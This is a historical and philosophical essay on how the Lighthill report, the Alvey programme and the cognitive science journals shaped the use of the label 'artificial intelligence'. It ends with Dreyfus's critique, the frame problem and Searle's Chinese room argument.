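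Roger Needham, of the Computer Laboratory at Cambridge, doubted that there was much theory to find, but he allowed one example, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about searching for the shortest route. Suppose a program always extends the route for which the distance covered so far, plus an estimate of the distance remaining, is smallest. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route that the program chooses to extend will be a shortest one. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is never too high, because no road can be shorter. The theorem isn't about any particular product and doesn't depend on how people plan journeys, so category B had at least one result in 1973, although one theorem is a weak basis for a national programme.

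Needham also thought that AI researchers took credit for other people's ideas. Sutherland had written that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning, and had presented this as a recent insight. Needham had first met the idea sixteen years earlier, in work on processing language by computer, and it was not new then. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label to attach to a very mixed bunch of activities" and suggested that people might do well to forget it. He worried that the Council would punish sound attempts to make computers do new things if it decided AI was bad, and would waste money if it decided AI was good. He thought the term was too vague for the Council to have a policy about. One could accept this objection to grouping unlike projects together without holding any view on whether machines can think.

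McCarthy replied from Stanford in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories had no place for what should be AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving "independently of applications" and of how animals or humans do it. He had defined the field in much the same way in 1973. He argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

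That gives AI a subject of its own, but it is less useful to psychologists than they might hope. Every good chess player may have to look ahead, but the game doesn't determine how they do it, as the contrast between MATER and human players had already shown.

Overall, McCarthy judged that AI had been "only moderately successful". He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports the feat without explaining how the program works. He also criticized inventors of general schemes, including GPS, who had published predictions that did not come true. He and Lighthill disagreed less about AI's results than about what its researchers were trying to find out.

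### Longuet-Higgins and "cognitive science"

Bushell places Longuet-Higgins "firmly on Lighthill's side", which is fair when it comes to technology. Longuet-Higgins praised Lighthill's criticism of AI's practical ambitions and shared his doubts about robots. He also agreed that AI was justified mainly by what it could reveal about human thought.

Longuet-Higgins objected that Lighthill, by making the nervous system the heading for category C, seemed to care more about the brain's hardware than its software. An engineer can trace a computer's circuits, but understanding what the computer is doing also requires knowing its programs and the languages they are written in. Longuet-Higgins thought psychology should ask the corresponding questions about people. He expected that, for some time, the most valuable AI work would be programs that expressed abstract theories of abilities such as language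 and vision, rather than mathematical models of the brain.

Longuet-Higgins argued that the advantage of such programs was precision. Newell and Simon had valued them for the same reason, but he emphasized it more. He wrote that eliminating inadequate theories was no longer the main problem, because a theory's defects show up as soon as the program runs. That was too hopeful, since a program can run perfectly and still work in a way that no person does.

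He then asked which sciences AI was likely to enrich, and answered that it would be those directly relevant to human thought and perception. He called them the cognitive sciences and put them in four groups:

- mathematical, including logic and the theory of programs
- linguistic
- psychological
- physiological, including the study of the organs of the brain

Since nobody could ultimately study any of these in isolation, he suggested that "cognitive science in the singular" might be a better name.

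In Longuet-Higgins's comment, AI was the source of the new ideas rather than one of the four groups, and cognitive science would benefit from them. He kept using the term "artificial intelligence" for work he admired, and he called a program that understood language its most impressive achievement. He even had some sympathy for Sutherland's "basic" AI. Reading an aunt's handwriting, planning a strategy in chess and following a remark at a noisy party all seemed to him to draw on the same general skill of rapidly combining a wide range of knowledge. So the comment is poor evidence that he coined "cognitive science" to get away from AI.

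A simpler motive is that he needed a name for his kind of research. The University of Edinburgh's *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins* describes him as unsure what to call it. He signed his comment from the Theoretical Psychology Unit, and he had taken a leading part in starting a School of Epistemics, which brought together people at Edinburgh interested in the mind. Neither name covered logic, language, psychology and the brain as plainly as "cognitive science" did.

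It is less certain than the usual story suggests that Longuet-Higgins was the first to use the phrase "cognitive science". Shapiro (2022), in *Antedating of "Cognitive Science"*, reported that the *Oxford English Dictionary* had no example before 1975, and pointed to Longuet-Higgins's 1973 comment, published in a British research council's report, as an earlier one. There may be still earlier uses, because the phrase joins two ordinary words that other people could easily have put together independently.

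In 1974 Longuet-Higgins resigned from Edinburgh and moved to Sussex. Bushell thinks his refusal to defend the department can't have helped his relations with Michie and probably hastened the move. Lighthill, writing to the research council in 1982, blamed difficulties at Edinburgh for the loss of both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. He had a motive to do so, since the alternative was to blame his own report, but the report can't explain Gregory's departure, which came two years before it existed.

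The clearest evidence that Longuet-Higgins avoided the label comes from later in his career when, according to Bushell, he was more comfortable with the description "cognitive scientist" than "AI researcher". He still did work that many people would call AI, including algorithms for computer vision at Sussex, which Bushell credits with laying the groundwork for much of today's image recognition.

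### The Alvey programme's substitute name

According to Chilton Computing, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale. Michie recalls that the Edinburgh robot project, FREDDY, lost its support in February 1973 and that most of the trained researchers who lost their posts found work abroad.

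In 1990 he described the report's effect as a "shotgun divorce" between cognitive science and knowledge engineering, which is the building of programs that contain an expert's knowledge. He claimed that the report still influenced the Alvey programme, the British government's large 1980s effort in information technology. Officials and their advisers were so sensitive about the discredited bridge, he wrote, that they launched the programme "in scrupulous avoidance" of the term "artificial intelligence" and used "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", or IKBS, instead. He thought the new name let them support adventurous software without appearing to revive what Lighthill had condemned.

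Michie thought the name affected which projects got money. Planning and search could pass as operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations efficiently, and researchers could justify logic programming without mentioning AI. Machine learning was harder to justify under another name. He says individuals and companies had to rescue some of it without government money.

The new name is easier to confirm than the reason for it. Chilton Computing dates a research council meeting on Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems to September 1982, and Alvey took over the meeting's findings, so the name was in use before the programme adopted it. Michie was guarded about the motive, writing that the name was "a device, it may be". Some people in official circles still used the old term. Agar cites an October 1982 report, "Artificial Intelligence research in the UK", by Peter Swinnerton-Dyer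 and Needham, who nine years earlier had suggested forgetting the label. The report recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

Michie's recollections also call for some caution. In his 1973 comment he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot, but did not want anyone to operate or explain it.

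The division that Michie blamed on Lighthill already partly existed. The committee review that he preferred to Lighthill's report had grouped certain topics as machine intelligence because none of them seemed to require "the study of human thought or perception". Longuet-Higgins ridiculed this, remarking that analytical chemistry would pass the same test. When Sutherland proposed a single panel to fund all formal work on cognition, Michie objected. Although he still believed in a common theory, by 1973 he wanted the Engineering Board to pay for AI oriented towards automation and the Science Board to pay for AI oriented towards the brain, and he said that separate provision would "reflect scientific reality".

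Michie used expert systems, programs that make decisions in a specialist's field, to illustrate the harm done by the split. Many engineers built these systems by asking experts for their rules. Psychologists could have warned them that people often lose the ability to describe a skill as it becomes automatic. For example, a skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds but may need several minutes to fill in the letters on a diagram of the keyboard. Michie recommended recording the expert's decisions and having a program infer the rules from them.

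His advice agrees with what Ericsson and Simon had said about the limits of verbal reports, but it is weak evidence against Lighthill. Michie says that the same method of questioning experts also led to disappointment in Japan and other countries, where the British research council had no say, so engineers there evidently ignored psychology without Lighthill's influence.

### Britain and the United States

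The British dispute explains even less about the United States. Michie estimated in 1973 that American AI was at least twenty times the size of the British effort. Much of its money came from the Defense Department's research agency, so neither Lighthill nor the Council could close an American laboratory. The nearest American parallel came in 1966, when the government stopped funding machine translation after a critical review by the National Academy of Sciences, but that concerned only one application of AI.

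The dispute also came too late to explain why researchers first kept their distance from the label. Newell and Simon called their work "complex information processing" in the 1950s, and Feigenbaum and Feldman separated AI from the simulation of thought in their anthology ten years before the Council published Lighthill's report. When Americans founded a journal and a society for cognitive science later in the 1970s, they had their own reasons, and many of them worked in AI.

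## How artificial intelligence lost its place in the cognitive science journals and societies

The Americans who founded a journal and a society for cognitive science in the late 1970s used the term "artificial intelligence" openly. According to Schunn, Crowley and Okada, in *Cognitive Science: Interdisciplinarity Now and Then*, the journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977 with the subtitle "A multidisciplinary journal of artificial intelligence, psychology, and language" on its cover. Forty years later, most of its authors were psychologists, and few of the papers it received came from AI. Cognitive scientists may have turned against AI, or AI researchers may have found other places to publish.

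### The founding of the journal and the society

The AI researchers Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak started the journal with Allan Collins, a psychologist who also did AI research. In 1979 Schank and Collins incorporated the Cognitive Science Society with Don Norman, another psychologist who had worked in AI. Gentner (2010), in *Psychology in Cognitive Science*, writes that the psychologists who embraced the new field felt they had a lot to learn from AI. Psychology had only recently turned away from behaviourism, whose followers thought it unscientific to discuss internal mental processes. AI researchers had ways of describing such processes exactly.

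They could also describe what a person has to know. Any theory of how people answer questions or make plans assumes something about how they store the relevant facts, and the theory stays vague until someone spells that assumption out. Gentner's example is the AI researcher Pat Hayes's account of how people understand liquids, which contained more than 80 statements, such as that unsupported water on a flat surface will spread out. Hayes did not think people could recite these statements, but someone who rushes to put a cloth in the path of spilled water has inferred that the water will spread.

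Much of the journal's first issue was about representing knowledge in this way. Collins opened it with a short essay, "Why cognitive science?", in which he looked forward to a synthesis of AI, psychology and linguistics. His list of the field's tools included protocol analysis, means-ends analysis and production systems, all of which Newell and Simon had used. Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd described KRL, a computer language for representing knowledge. Wendy Lehnert wrote about how people and computers answer questions, and Andrew Ortony and Richard Anderson about descriptions and memory for meaning. Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert called their article "Artificial intelligence, language, and the study of knowledge".

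The society's first conference, in 1979, had a similar mix. Newell, Simon, Schank and Winograd gave four of the six main talks, and Norman and the philosopher John Searle gave the other two. Simon, who had once complained about the word "artificial", called cognitive science the newest science of "artificial phenomena" in the title of his talk.

In 1978 a committee that included the psychologist George Miller reported on the state of the field to advisers of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. According to the report, the researchers' common objective was "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain realises them (quoted in Gentner, 2019, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*). The committee drew a diagram with solid lines marking strong ties between six disciplines: psychology, AI, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology.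 In Gentner's account, psychology had strong ties to all the others, and AI to psychology, linguistics and neuroscience.

The diagram caused controversy at the time, but the wording of the objective, which concerned the mind and the brain, may have mattered more in the long run. AI researchers could help with that objective, but those who wanted to build useful machines, or to study intelligence apart from people, had a different one.

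The society took over the journal in 1980. A merger in 1984 with *Cognition and Brain Theory* brought in more neuroscience and philosophy, and for several years the subtitle was "Incorporating Cognition and Brain Theory", with no mention of AI. In 1988 the editors put artificial intelligence back in the subtitle, first in an alphabetical list of five disciplines, and they kept it there when they added anthropology and education in 1997. The subtitle was a poor guide to the contents. Schunn and colleagues found no article whose first author belonged to an anthropology department, and AI researchers were becoming scarcer in the journal during these years.

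### Who wrote for the journal

Schunn and colleagues looked up the department of each article's first author. In the journal's first five years, 41% of first authors were in computer science. By 2002, 64% were in psychology. The researchers also classified 5,349 of the works that authors cited in nine sample years between 1977 and 1995. Authors cited more computer science than psychology at the start of that period and more psychology at the end.

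Gentner took the first two issues of the journal in 1978, 1988, 1998 and 2008 and counted the authors by discipline. Psychologists made up about a quarter of the authors in 1978 and over half in 2008. She joked that at this rate they would have vanquished the other fields by 2038. Her sample is small. Early issues usually held three to five articles, so the 1978 figure probably rests on ten at most. But her result agrees with the larger count by Schunn and colleagues.

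Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, examined submissions instead, using the disciplines that authors listed for their papers. According to Gentner's report of his figures, AI and computer science fell from 25.3% of submissions in 2002–2006 (2002–2008 according to a later paper) to 11.6% in 2015–2019. The percentages for all disciplines add up to more than 100, so authors must have been able to list more than one.

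Psychology's share also fell during Cooper's period, from 78.0% to 70.7%, so the usual description of these changes as a takeover by psychology doesn't fit those years. The takeover had happened earlier, and AI kept shrinking after psychology had stopped growing. Linguistics grew from 21.3% to 25.2%, much of it in the psychology of language, but that growth is not nearly enough to account for the fall in AI.

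The number of AI papers may have fallen less than their share. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) mentions a consistent rise in submissions to the society's outlets. If total submissions to the journal slightly more than doubled between Cooper's two periods, it would have received as many papers from AI in the second period as in the first.

Abburu and Mukherjee also give a more recent count, for 2012 to 2022. Psychology departments were home to 57% of first authors in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, another leading journal, combined, and 50% in the proceedings of the society's conference. Around 10% of first authors in *Cognitive Science* and the proceedings were in computer science. For comparison, 59% of first authors in *Psychological Science*, a general psychology journal, were in psychology departments. The true share of psychologists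 in the cognitive science outlets may be higher, because Abburu and Mukherjee counted departments with mixed names, such as "Psychological and Brain Sciences", separately.

They also compared the keywords authors gave their articles. The cognitive science and psychology journals covered much the same topics, including attention, memory and decision making. But "computational modelling" was among the ten most common keywords in the cognitive science journals and not in the psychology journals. So cognitive scientists kept building computer models after most AI researchers had left, and many of the people building them now worked in psychology departments.

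### What the counts leave out

An author's department is a fairly good guide to their training. Schunn and colleagues sent questionnaires to researchers who had written multi-author papers for the 1994 and 1995 conferences, and got answers for over 60% of the papers. When they left out industry, government and cognitive science departments, the author's training matched the department in 80% of cases. The most common mismatch was a computer scientist in a psychology department, at 31% of mismatches. Psychologists in computer science departments made up another 23%.

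But the questionnaires covered training, which does not determine what people call their work. A psychologist who writes a puzzle-solving program might call it AI, cognitive modelling or both, and would still count as a psychologist. Someone trained in computer science might reject the term AI and still count as a computer scientist. The mix of departments could therefore change without anyone changing their mind about the label.

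Cooper's figures come closer to measuring use of the label, because authors chose which disciplines to list. A researcher who models memory might have listed both psychology and computer science in 2004, but only psychology in 2018. This would be a small case of avoiding the label, though not necessarily from dislike of AI. However, the figures would look the same if the researcher had always listed only psychology and a colleague in AI had stopped submitting papers. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to follow individual authors over time or ask them directly.

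### Citations between the two fields

AI researchers kept reading *Cognitive Science* after many had stopped writing for it. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (Goldstone and Leydesdorff, 2009) sorted the journals that cited *Cognitive Science* in 1988 into five fields. AI journals accounted for 111 of the 442 citations, more than any other group, and journals on cognition were next with 101. *Cognitive Science* cited AI and computer science journals less than they cited it.

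The same imbalance existed in 2004. Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, found that articles published that year drew mainly on psychology and neighbouring disciplines, while a much wider range of fields cited them, including several related to computing. A simple quarrel does not easily explain this pattern, because computer scientists were still using the work of a field in which they published less and less.

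AI as a whole, however, moved away from psychology. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced citations from 1950 onwards in a large database, the Microsoft Academic Graph. It found that AI researchers relied less and less on psychology and cognitive science, and that modern AI papers refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. A blog post, *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), describes the paper's chart as showing references to psychology peaking in the mid-1960s and then falling steadily until 1990.

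If the blogger's description is right, the decline began about ten years before the journal was founded. Schank, Collins and Norman would then have been trying to join two fields that were already separating, and their later failure to keep AI would be easier to explain.

AI researchers still cite psychology, so the claim that they "stopped" goes too far. *The Incomplete Bridge*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), examined 3,962 papers on language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text) published at seven leading venues between 2023 and early 2025. About a quarter, 1,006, cited at least one work that a database classed as psychology and not as computer science. But this count gives a passing reference to a famous psychologist the same weight as an experiment borrowed in full. The paper also found that AI researchers often misapplied the theories they cited.

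### Why AI researchers left

Schunn and colleagues think the early drop in computer scientists was probably due to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which gave AI researchers their own journal and annual conference in the early 1980s. Researchers have limited time and travel money, so those with a well-attended meeting in their own discipline have less reason to attend an interdisciplinary one. This explanation fits the dates and doesn't require a dispute, but the dates are nearly all the evidence for it. Schunn and colleagues did not check whether people who left the society joined the association.

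Publishing habits may also have played a part, though they were probably not the main cause. Computer scientists give more weight to conference papers than psychologists do, so a count of journal articles could make AI look weaker than it was. If this were the main cause, computer scientists should have been much better represented at the Cognitive Science Society's conference, but Schunn and colleagues found roughly the same mix of disciplines among first authors there as in the journal.

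The computer scientists who did attend worked closely with psychologists. Of the papers with several authors, 47% in 1994 and 57% in 1995 had authors trained in different fields, and the most common pairing was a cognitive psychologist with a computer scientist.

Gentner partly blames reviewers. In 2010 she complained of "a degree of imperialism" among psychologists who insisted that no theory was worth publishing until someone had tested it on people. In 2019 she asked reviewers for the journal and the conference to stop requiring experiments and to accept a good simulation or an analysis of a body of text on its own merits. She knows the field well, but she offers no figures on rejected papers.

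Such a rule is a poor explanation for the first departures, though it would have put off AI researchers, whose usual evidence is a working program. When Schunn and colleagues classified the articles of 1996 and 1997, 34% presented only simulations and another 34% presented only psychological experiments. A further 17% combined methods, nearly always experiments with simulations. Referees at that time therefore accepted papers without new human data. Experiments had a larger share in 2002, so the complaint may be fairer for later years.

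Cooper's figures don't settle the matter either. They cover submissions, so referees cannot have caused the fall by rejecting papers, though authors who expect rejection may not submit. The society's leaders seem to have wanted more variety. Most of the past presidents, editors and conference organisers whom Schunn and colleagues consulted said they had tried to bring in other disciplines. One of the three researchers chaired the 2002 conference and saw psychology dominate it despite such attempts.

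The size of the disciplines explains little. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, points out that psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors as anthropology, which largely explains the shortage of anthropologists. But neuroscience has never had much presence in the society, even though its main conference had about 40,000 people when Schunn and colleagues wrote. AI's share of the journal also shrank while AI itself was growing.

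Money is a more plausible cause, but it is hard to separate from the others. Companies took up expert systems in the 1980s, which may have drawn AI researchers towards products and away from questions about people. This happened at about the same time as AI acquired its new association, so we cannot tell from a count of authors which mattered more. Money may also have had the opposite effect. Schunn and colleagues list several American funders of cognitive science, including the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency, and suggest that the funders' interest in practical problems, especially in education and training, may have helped to bring the disciplines together.

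Gentner attributes the later decline to jobs in industry, where many AI researchers work on projects that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition. Frank reports in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that companies have overtaken universities as the central hubs of AI research, which supports part of this explanation. The shift to industry could explain some of the fall in Cooper's figures after 2002, but it came too late to explain why computer scientists left in the 1980s. Researchers can also work for a company and still publish on the mind, so the kind of project must matter more than the employer.

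On this evidence, AI researchers left mostly because they had other places to go. Psychologists' standards may have discouraged some from coming back, but there is no sign in the counts that a dislike of the words "artificial intelligence" drove them out.

### Whether cognitive science failed

Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) argued in *What happened to cognitive science?* that the integrated science the founders wanted, with a cohesive subject matter, had never appeared. They took the decline of the other disciplines as one sign of this failure. For evidence they used the affiliations of the journal's authors (from 1,020 articles published since 2000), the journals it cited and was cited by, the doctoral training of cognitive science faculty, and the undergraduate courses in the field. They concluded that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science, and that universities showed a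 "striking lack of curricular consensus" in teaching it.

Gentner agreed that psychology had become too dominant but denied that anyone had promised a single theory. She asked two of the founders, Norman and Collins. Norman replied that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition, and that physics and biology don't have a single view of their subjects either. Collins said they had just thought that AI, psychology and computational linguistics "were addressing related issues" and needed a journal for the theoretical interactions between them. Cooper likewise argued that many early researchers never intended to create a unified discipline.

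The founders' answers are useful, but they were recalling their intentions after forty years, and Gentner had sent them the article she was disputing. Collins sounded more ambitious in 1977, when he wrote that the synthesis of the three fields had made possible a "paradigm shift in the study of cognition". He was promising more than a shared journal, though much less than one theory of the mind. Núñez and colleagues were therefore right that the early hopes included some kind of integration, although they seem to have set the standard higher than the founders did.

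Gentner thought that a fixed theory would have harmed the field. In its early years most cognitive scientists assumed that the mind works with symbols, but the journal and the conference included researchers who rejected that assumption in the 1980s, despite some scathing exchanges. She compared cognitive scientists to people with different languages who have gathered to solve a common problem, and who do better to learn a little of each other's languages than to wait for a new one to emerge.

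Others thought that Núñez and colleagues had measured the wrong things. In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) argued that the criteria did not reflect the true nature of the field, which they considered thriving in both research and education. Schunn (2019) wrote in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* that it was premature to argue for the field's end. Bender looked at the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, and found a wider range of subjects. Nearly a third of its 42 themed collections between 2009 and 2018 included some anthropology. But its editors recruit work from outside the mainstream, so this range is better evidence of what they want than of what cognitive scientists would submit unprompted.

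Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), both in computer science departments, wrote the reply that discussed AI most. In *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, they attributed psychology's dominance to the society's own goal, which its website gave as "understanding the nature of the human mind". Cognitive psychologists have the same goal. Many had also adopted computer models, possibly under the influence of cognitive science, so the two fields no longer differed much in method. AI researchers had other goals and became occasional partners.

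This explanation goes deeper than the one about rival conferences because it suggests why AI researchers preferred those conferences. It also matches the objective in the Sloan report, which was about the mind from the start. But the founders had much the same objective in the 1970s, when AI researchers filled the journal. The difference later was that fewer AI researchers thought, as Newell and Simon had, that explaining people and building intelligent machines were the same problem.

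Rosenbloom and Forbus proposed to bring AI back by widening the goal of cognitive science to cover intelligence in humans, animals, machines and "in the abstract", a phrase they took from a definition by Simon and Craig Kaplan. AI would then be as central to the field as psychology. They also wanted the field to accept theories that go beyond the experimental data, and to learn from practical applications. They did not want to define the field by the idea that thinking is computation, because they believed a science should be defined by what it studies and because the idea might turn out to be false.

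Their wider goal, which is close to McCarthy's 1973 definition of AI, would make room for AI researchers who have no interest in modelling people. Psychologists would then share their journal with work that may never explain anything a person does. According to Gentner, some of their referees already reject such work.

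## Arguments that manipulating symbols is not thinking

Most founders of the journal and the society assumed that thinking is largely symbol manipulation. Philosophers had been attacking that assumption since the 1960s. If they persuaded psychologists, cognitive scientists kept their distance from AI partly for intellectual reasons, and not only because of where AI researchers chose to publish.

Four of their arguments became especially well known. Some are about what a program can do, some about whether it explains how people think, and some about whether it has a mind. The differences matter because cognitive modellers need their programs to explain how people think, but don't need them to have minds.

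### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

In 1964 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus assessed Newell and Simon's work for the RAND Corporation. Brey (2001) writes that Dreyfus got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, and that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). Seymour Papert of MIT accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments" in a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

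One of Dreyfus's examples was a chess player whom Simon had quoted thinking aloud. The player noticed that a rook was undefended, then worked through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus agreed that working through the moves resembled a program's search, but he asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move, which seemed too few to check every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus thought that a vague awareness of the whole board had made one part of it look interesting.

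His example of relevance was betting on horses. A program could compare the horses' ages, jockeys and past results, and Dreyfus allowed that it might do better than an average tipster. But one of the horses may be allergic to goldenrod, or a jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program that checks every fact of this kind will never finish, and a program that ignores them all will sometimes lose to a person who saw that one of them mattered. His argument comes to this:

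1. A program can use a fact only if someone has supplied it explicitly, or supplied a rule for finding it.
2. Outside closed domains such as chess, nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter.
3. People still respond to what matters, without going through a list.
4. So people do not think by applying explicit rules to explicit facts, and programs that work this way cannot match them.

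Dreyfus developed the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Alberts (2020) notes in *Not cheating on the Turing Test* that a later edition included the problem of turning skills, or "know-how", into statements of fact. For example, a person can learn every rule for riding a bicycle and still fall off.

The best reply to the chess example is that people can't reliably observe their own thinking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, compares introspection to watching a stage magician from the audience, where too much is hidden. The player may therefore have searched without knowing it. Dreyfus had asked why, in that case, anyone would switch from fast unconscious search to slow conscious search. But a symbolic theory doesn't have to treat noticing as a search through moves. A production system can have a rule whose condition is an undefended piece, just as it can have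 one for an open file. This works in chess because the programmer knows what sorts of thing can matter, but it doesn't help with the goldenrod example.

Dreyfus also attacked the evidence for GPS. Newell and Simon had claimed to explain their engineering student's behaviour completely, with five exceptions. Dreyfus compared this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That standard is too strict for a first theory of how someone solves a puzzle, and Dreyfus accepted that a working hypothesis may have exceptions. But he was right to take the exceptions seriously, since the student went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS had no way to do.

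Dreyfus's forecast of what computers would do has held up poorly, though his claim about how people think has lasted better. He had seen stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks now outperform people in all of these except problem solving, an exception that is already out of date. The networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had expected to be the wrong kind of machine for much of this work. However, they learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so their success is poor evidence that explicit rules can capture a skill.

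### The frame problem

AI researchers themselves ran into a narrower difficulty when they tried to make programs reason about actions. In 1969, McCarthy and Pat Hayes described it and named it the frame problem, which is how to state in logic what an action changes without having to state everything it leaves unchanged.

Suppose a red box with a closed lid is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it into the garden. A program has three statements about actions: painting a box changes its colour, moving it changes its position, and opening it changes the state of its lid. The program can prove that the box is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because its statements don't rule out that moving a box also changes its colour. The programmer has to add statements about what each action does not change, called frame axioms.

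| Action | Colour | Position | Lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | Changes | Frame axiom | Frame axiom |
| Move | Frame axiom | Changes | Frame axiom |
| Open | Frame axiom | Frame axiom | Changes |

The programmer needs six more statements to support the three useful ones. If there are M actions and N properties, and each action changes only one property, the programmer needs M statements about changes and M × (N − 1) frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is 100 statements about what changes and 99,900 about what stays the same.

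The obvious remedy is a general rule that an action does not change a property unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains why ordinary logic cannot express this rule. In ordinary logic, new information never cancels an old conclusion. But if the program has concluded that the box stayed blue and is then told that someone moved it into a pot of red paint, it has to withdraw that conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel an old conclusion.

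These had problems too. In a famous example from 1987 by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a man. A program that assumes as little change as possible may conclude that the man dies, but it may equally conclude that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survived, since this involves no more changes. Later methods dealt with such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical problem as "more-or-less solved".

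Philosophers had meanwhile applied the name "frame problem" to a wider problem. Dennett illustrated it with three imaginary robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but fails to work out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come too. The second robot is designed to consider the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

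In the wider argument, a thinker who draws conclusions from stored sentences must somehow stick to the relevant ones. But almost any fact could be relevant, depending on the context. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A rule for choosing relevant facts needs another rule for recognising the context, which needs another in turn. People don't get stuck in this regress, so Dreyfus and others concluded that they can't be thinking in this way.

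Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' versions "merely superficially related" to the original. The logical solutions do leave the wider problem almost entirely unsolved, since a program can have a rule for assuming that things stay the same and still have no way to select which facts to consider.

One practical reply is that programs needn't be perfect. Many update only what an action is known to affect. A robot that works this way might move the cup without registering that a spoon inside it has moved too, but people make similar mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this doesn't explain what determines when people or programs stop checking for effects. Dennett accepted that the problem was deep but argued that it wasn't unique to AI. Anyone who makes a sandwich relies on countless facts too ordinary to notice, such as that beer in the glass is no longer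 in the bottle. Any theory of thinking has to explain how people use such facts, and Dennett credited AI with discovering a problem that generations of philosophers had missed.

Dennett's reply defends AI well as a way to find out what thinking requires, but it doesn't show that symbolic programs have met the requirement. Psychologists have more reason to worry about this than engineers do. An engineer can ignore the objection and still build a useful program for a narrow job, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A psychologist who thinks that people reason from stored sentences still has to explain how they find the right ones, whatever the work is called.

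### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle used the work of Roger Schank, a co-founder of the Cognitive Science Society, as his main example of what was wrong with AI.

Schank's programs answered questions about stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with general information about restaurants can answer that he did not. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses precisely.

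To test strong AI, Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, and identify them only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and his responses as answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued as follows:

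1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their form.
2. Searle could follow any such rules for Chinese and still not understand a word of it.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and he thought an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers. But he denied that a machine could understand just because it ran the right program.

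The most common objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that Searle himself doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also rejected the idea that a subsystem inside him would understand it, because that subsystem would know nothing about hamburgers, only which squiggle follows which. He added that, by the same reasoning, his stomach might have to count as understanding, since it can also be described as processing information.

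Memorising the rules is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having them on paper made the difference, but it is less effective against the subsystem version. Searle's failure to understand Chinese settles the matter only if nothing inside him can understand what he doesn't, and his opponents deny this. Searle fairly accused them of assuming that the system understands because it gives the right answers, but he in turn assumed that a system that manipulates symbols by their shape can't know about hamburgers.

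According to the robot reply, the program doesn't understand because it has no contact with the world. A computer with a camera, arms and legs could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle noted that this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Again, this shows only that the man doesn't understand, and a defender of the robot can say that he is only a part of it.

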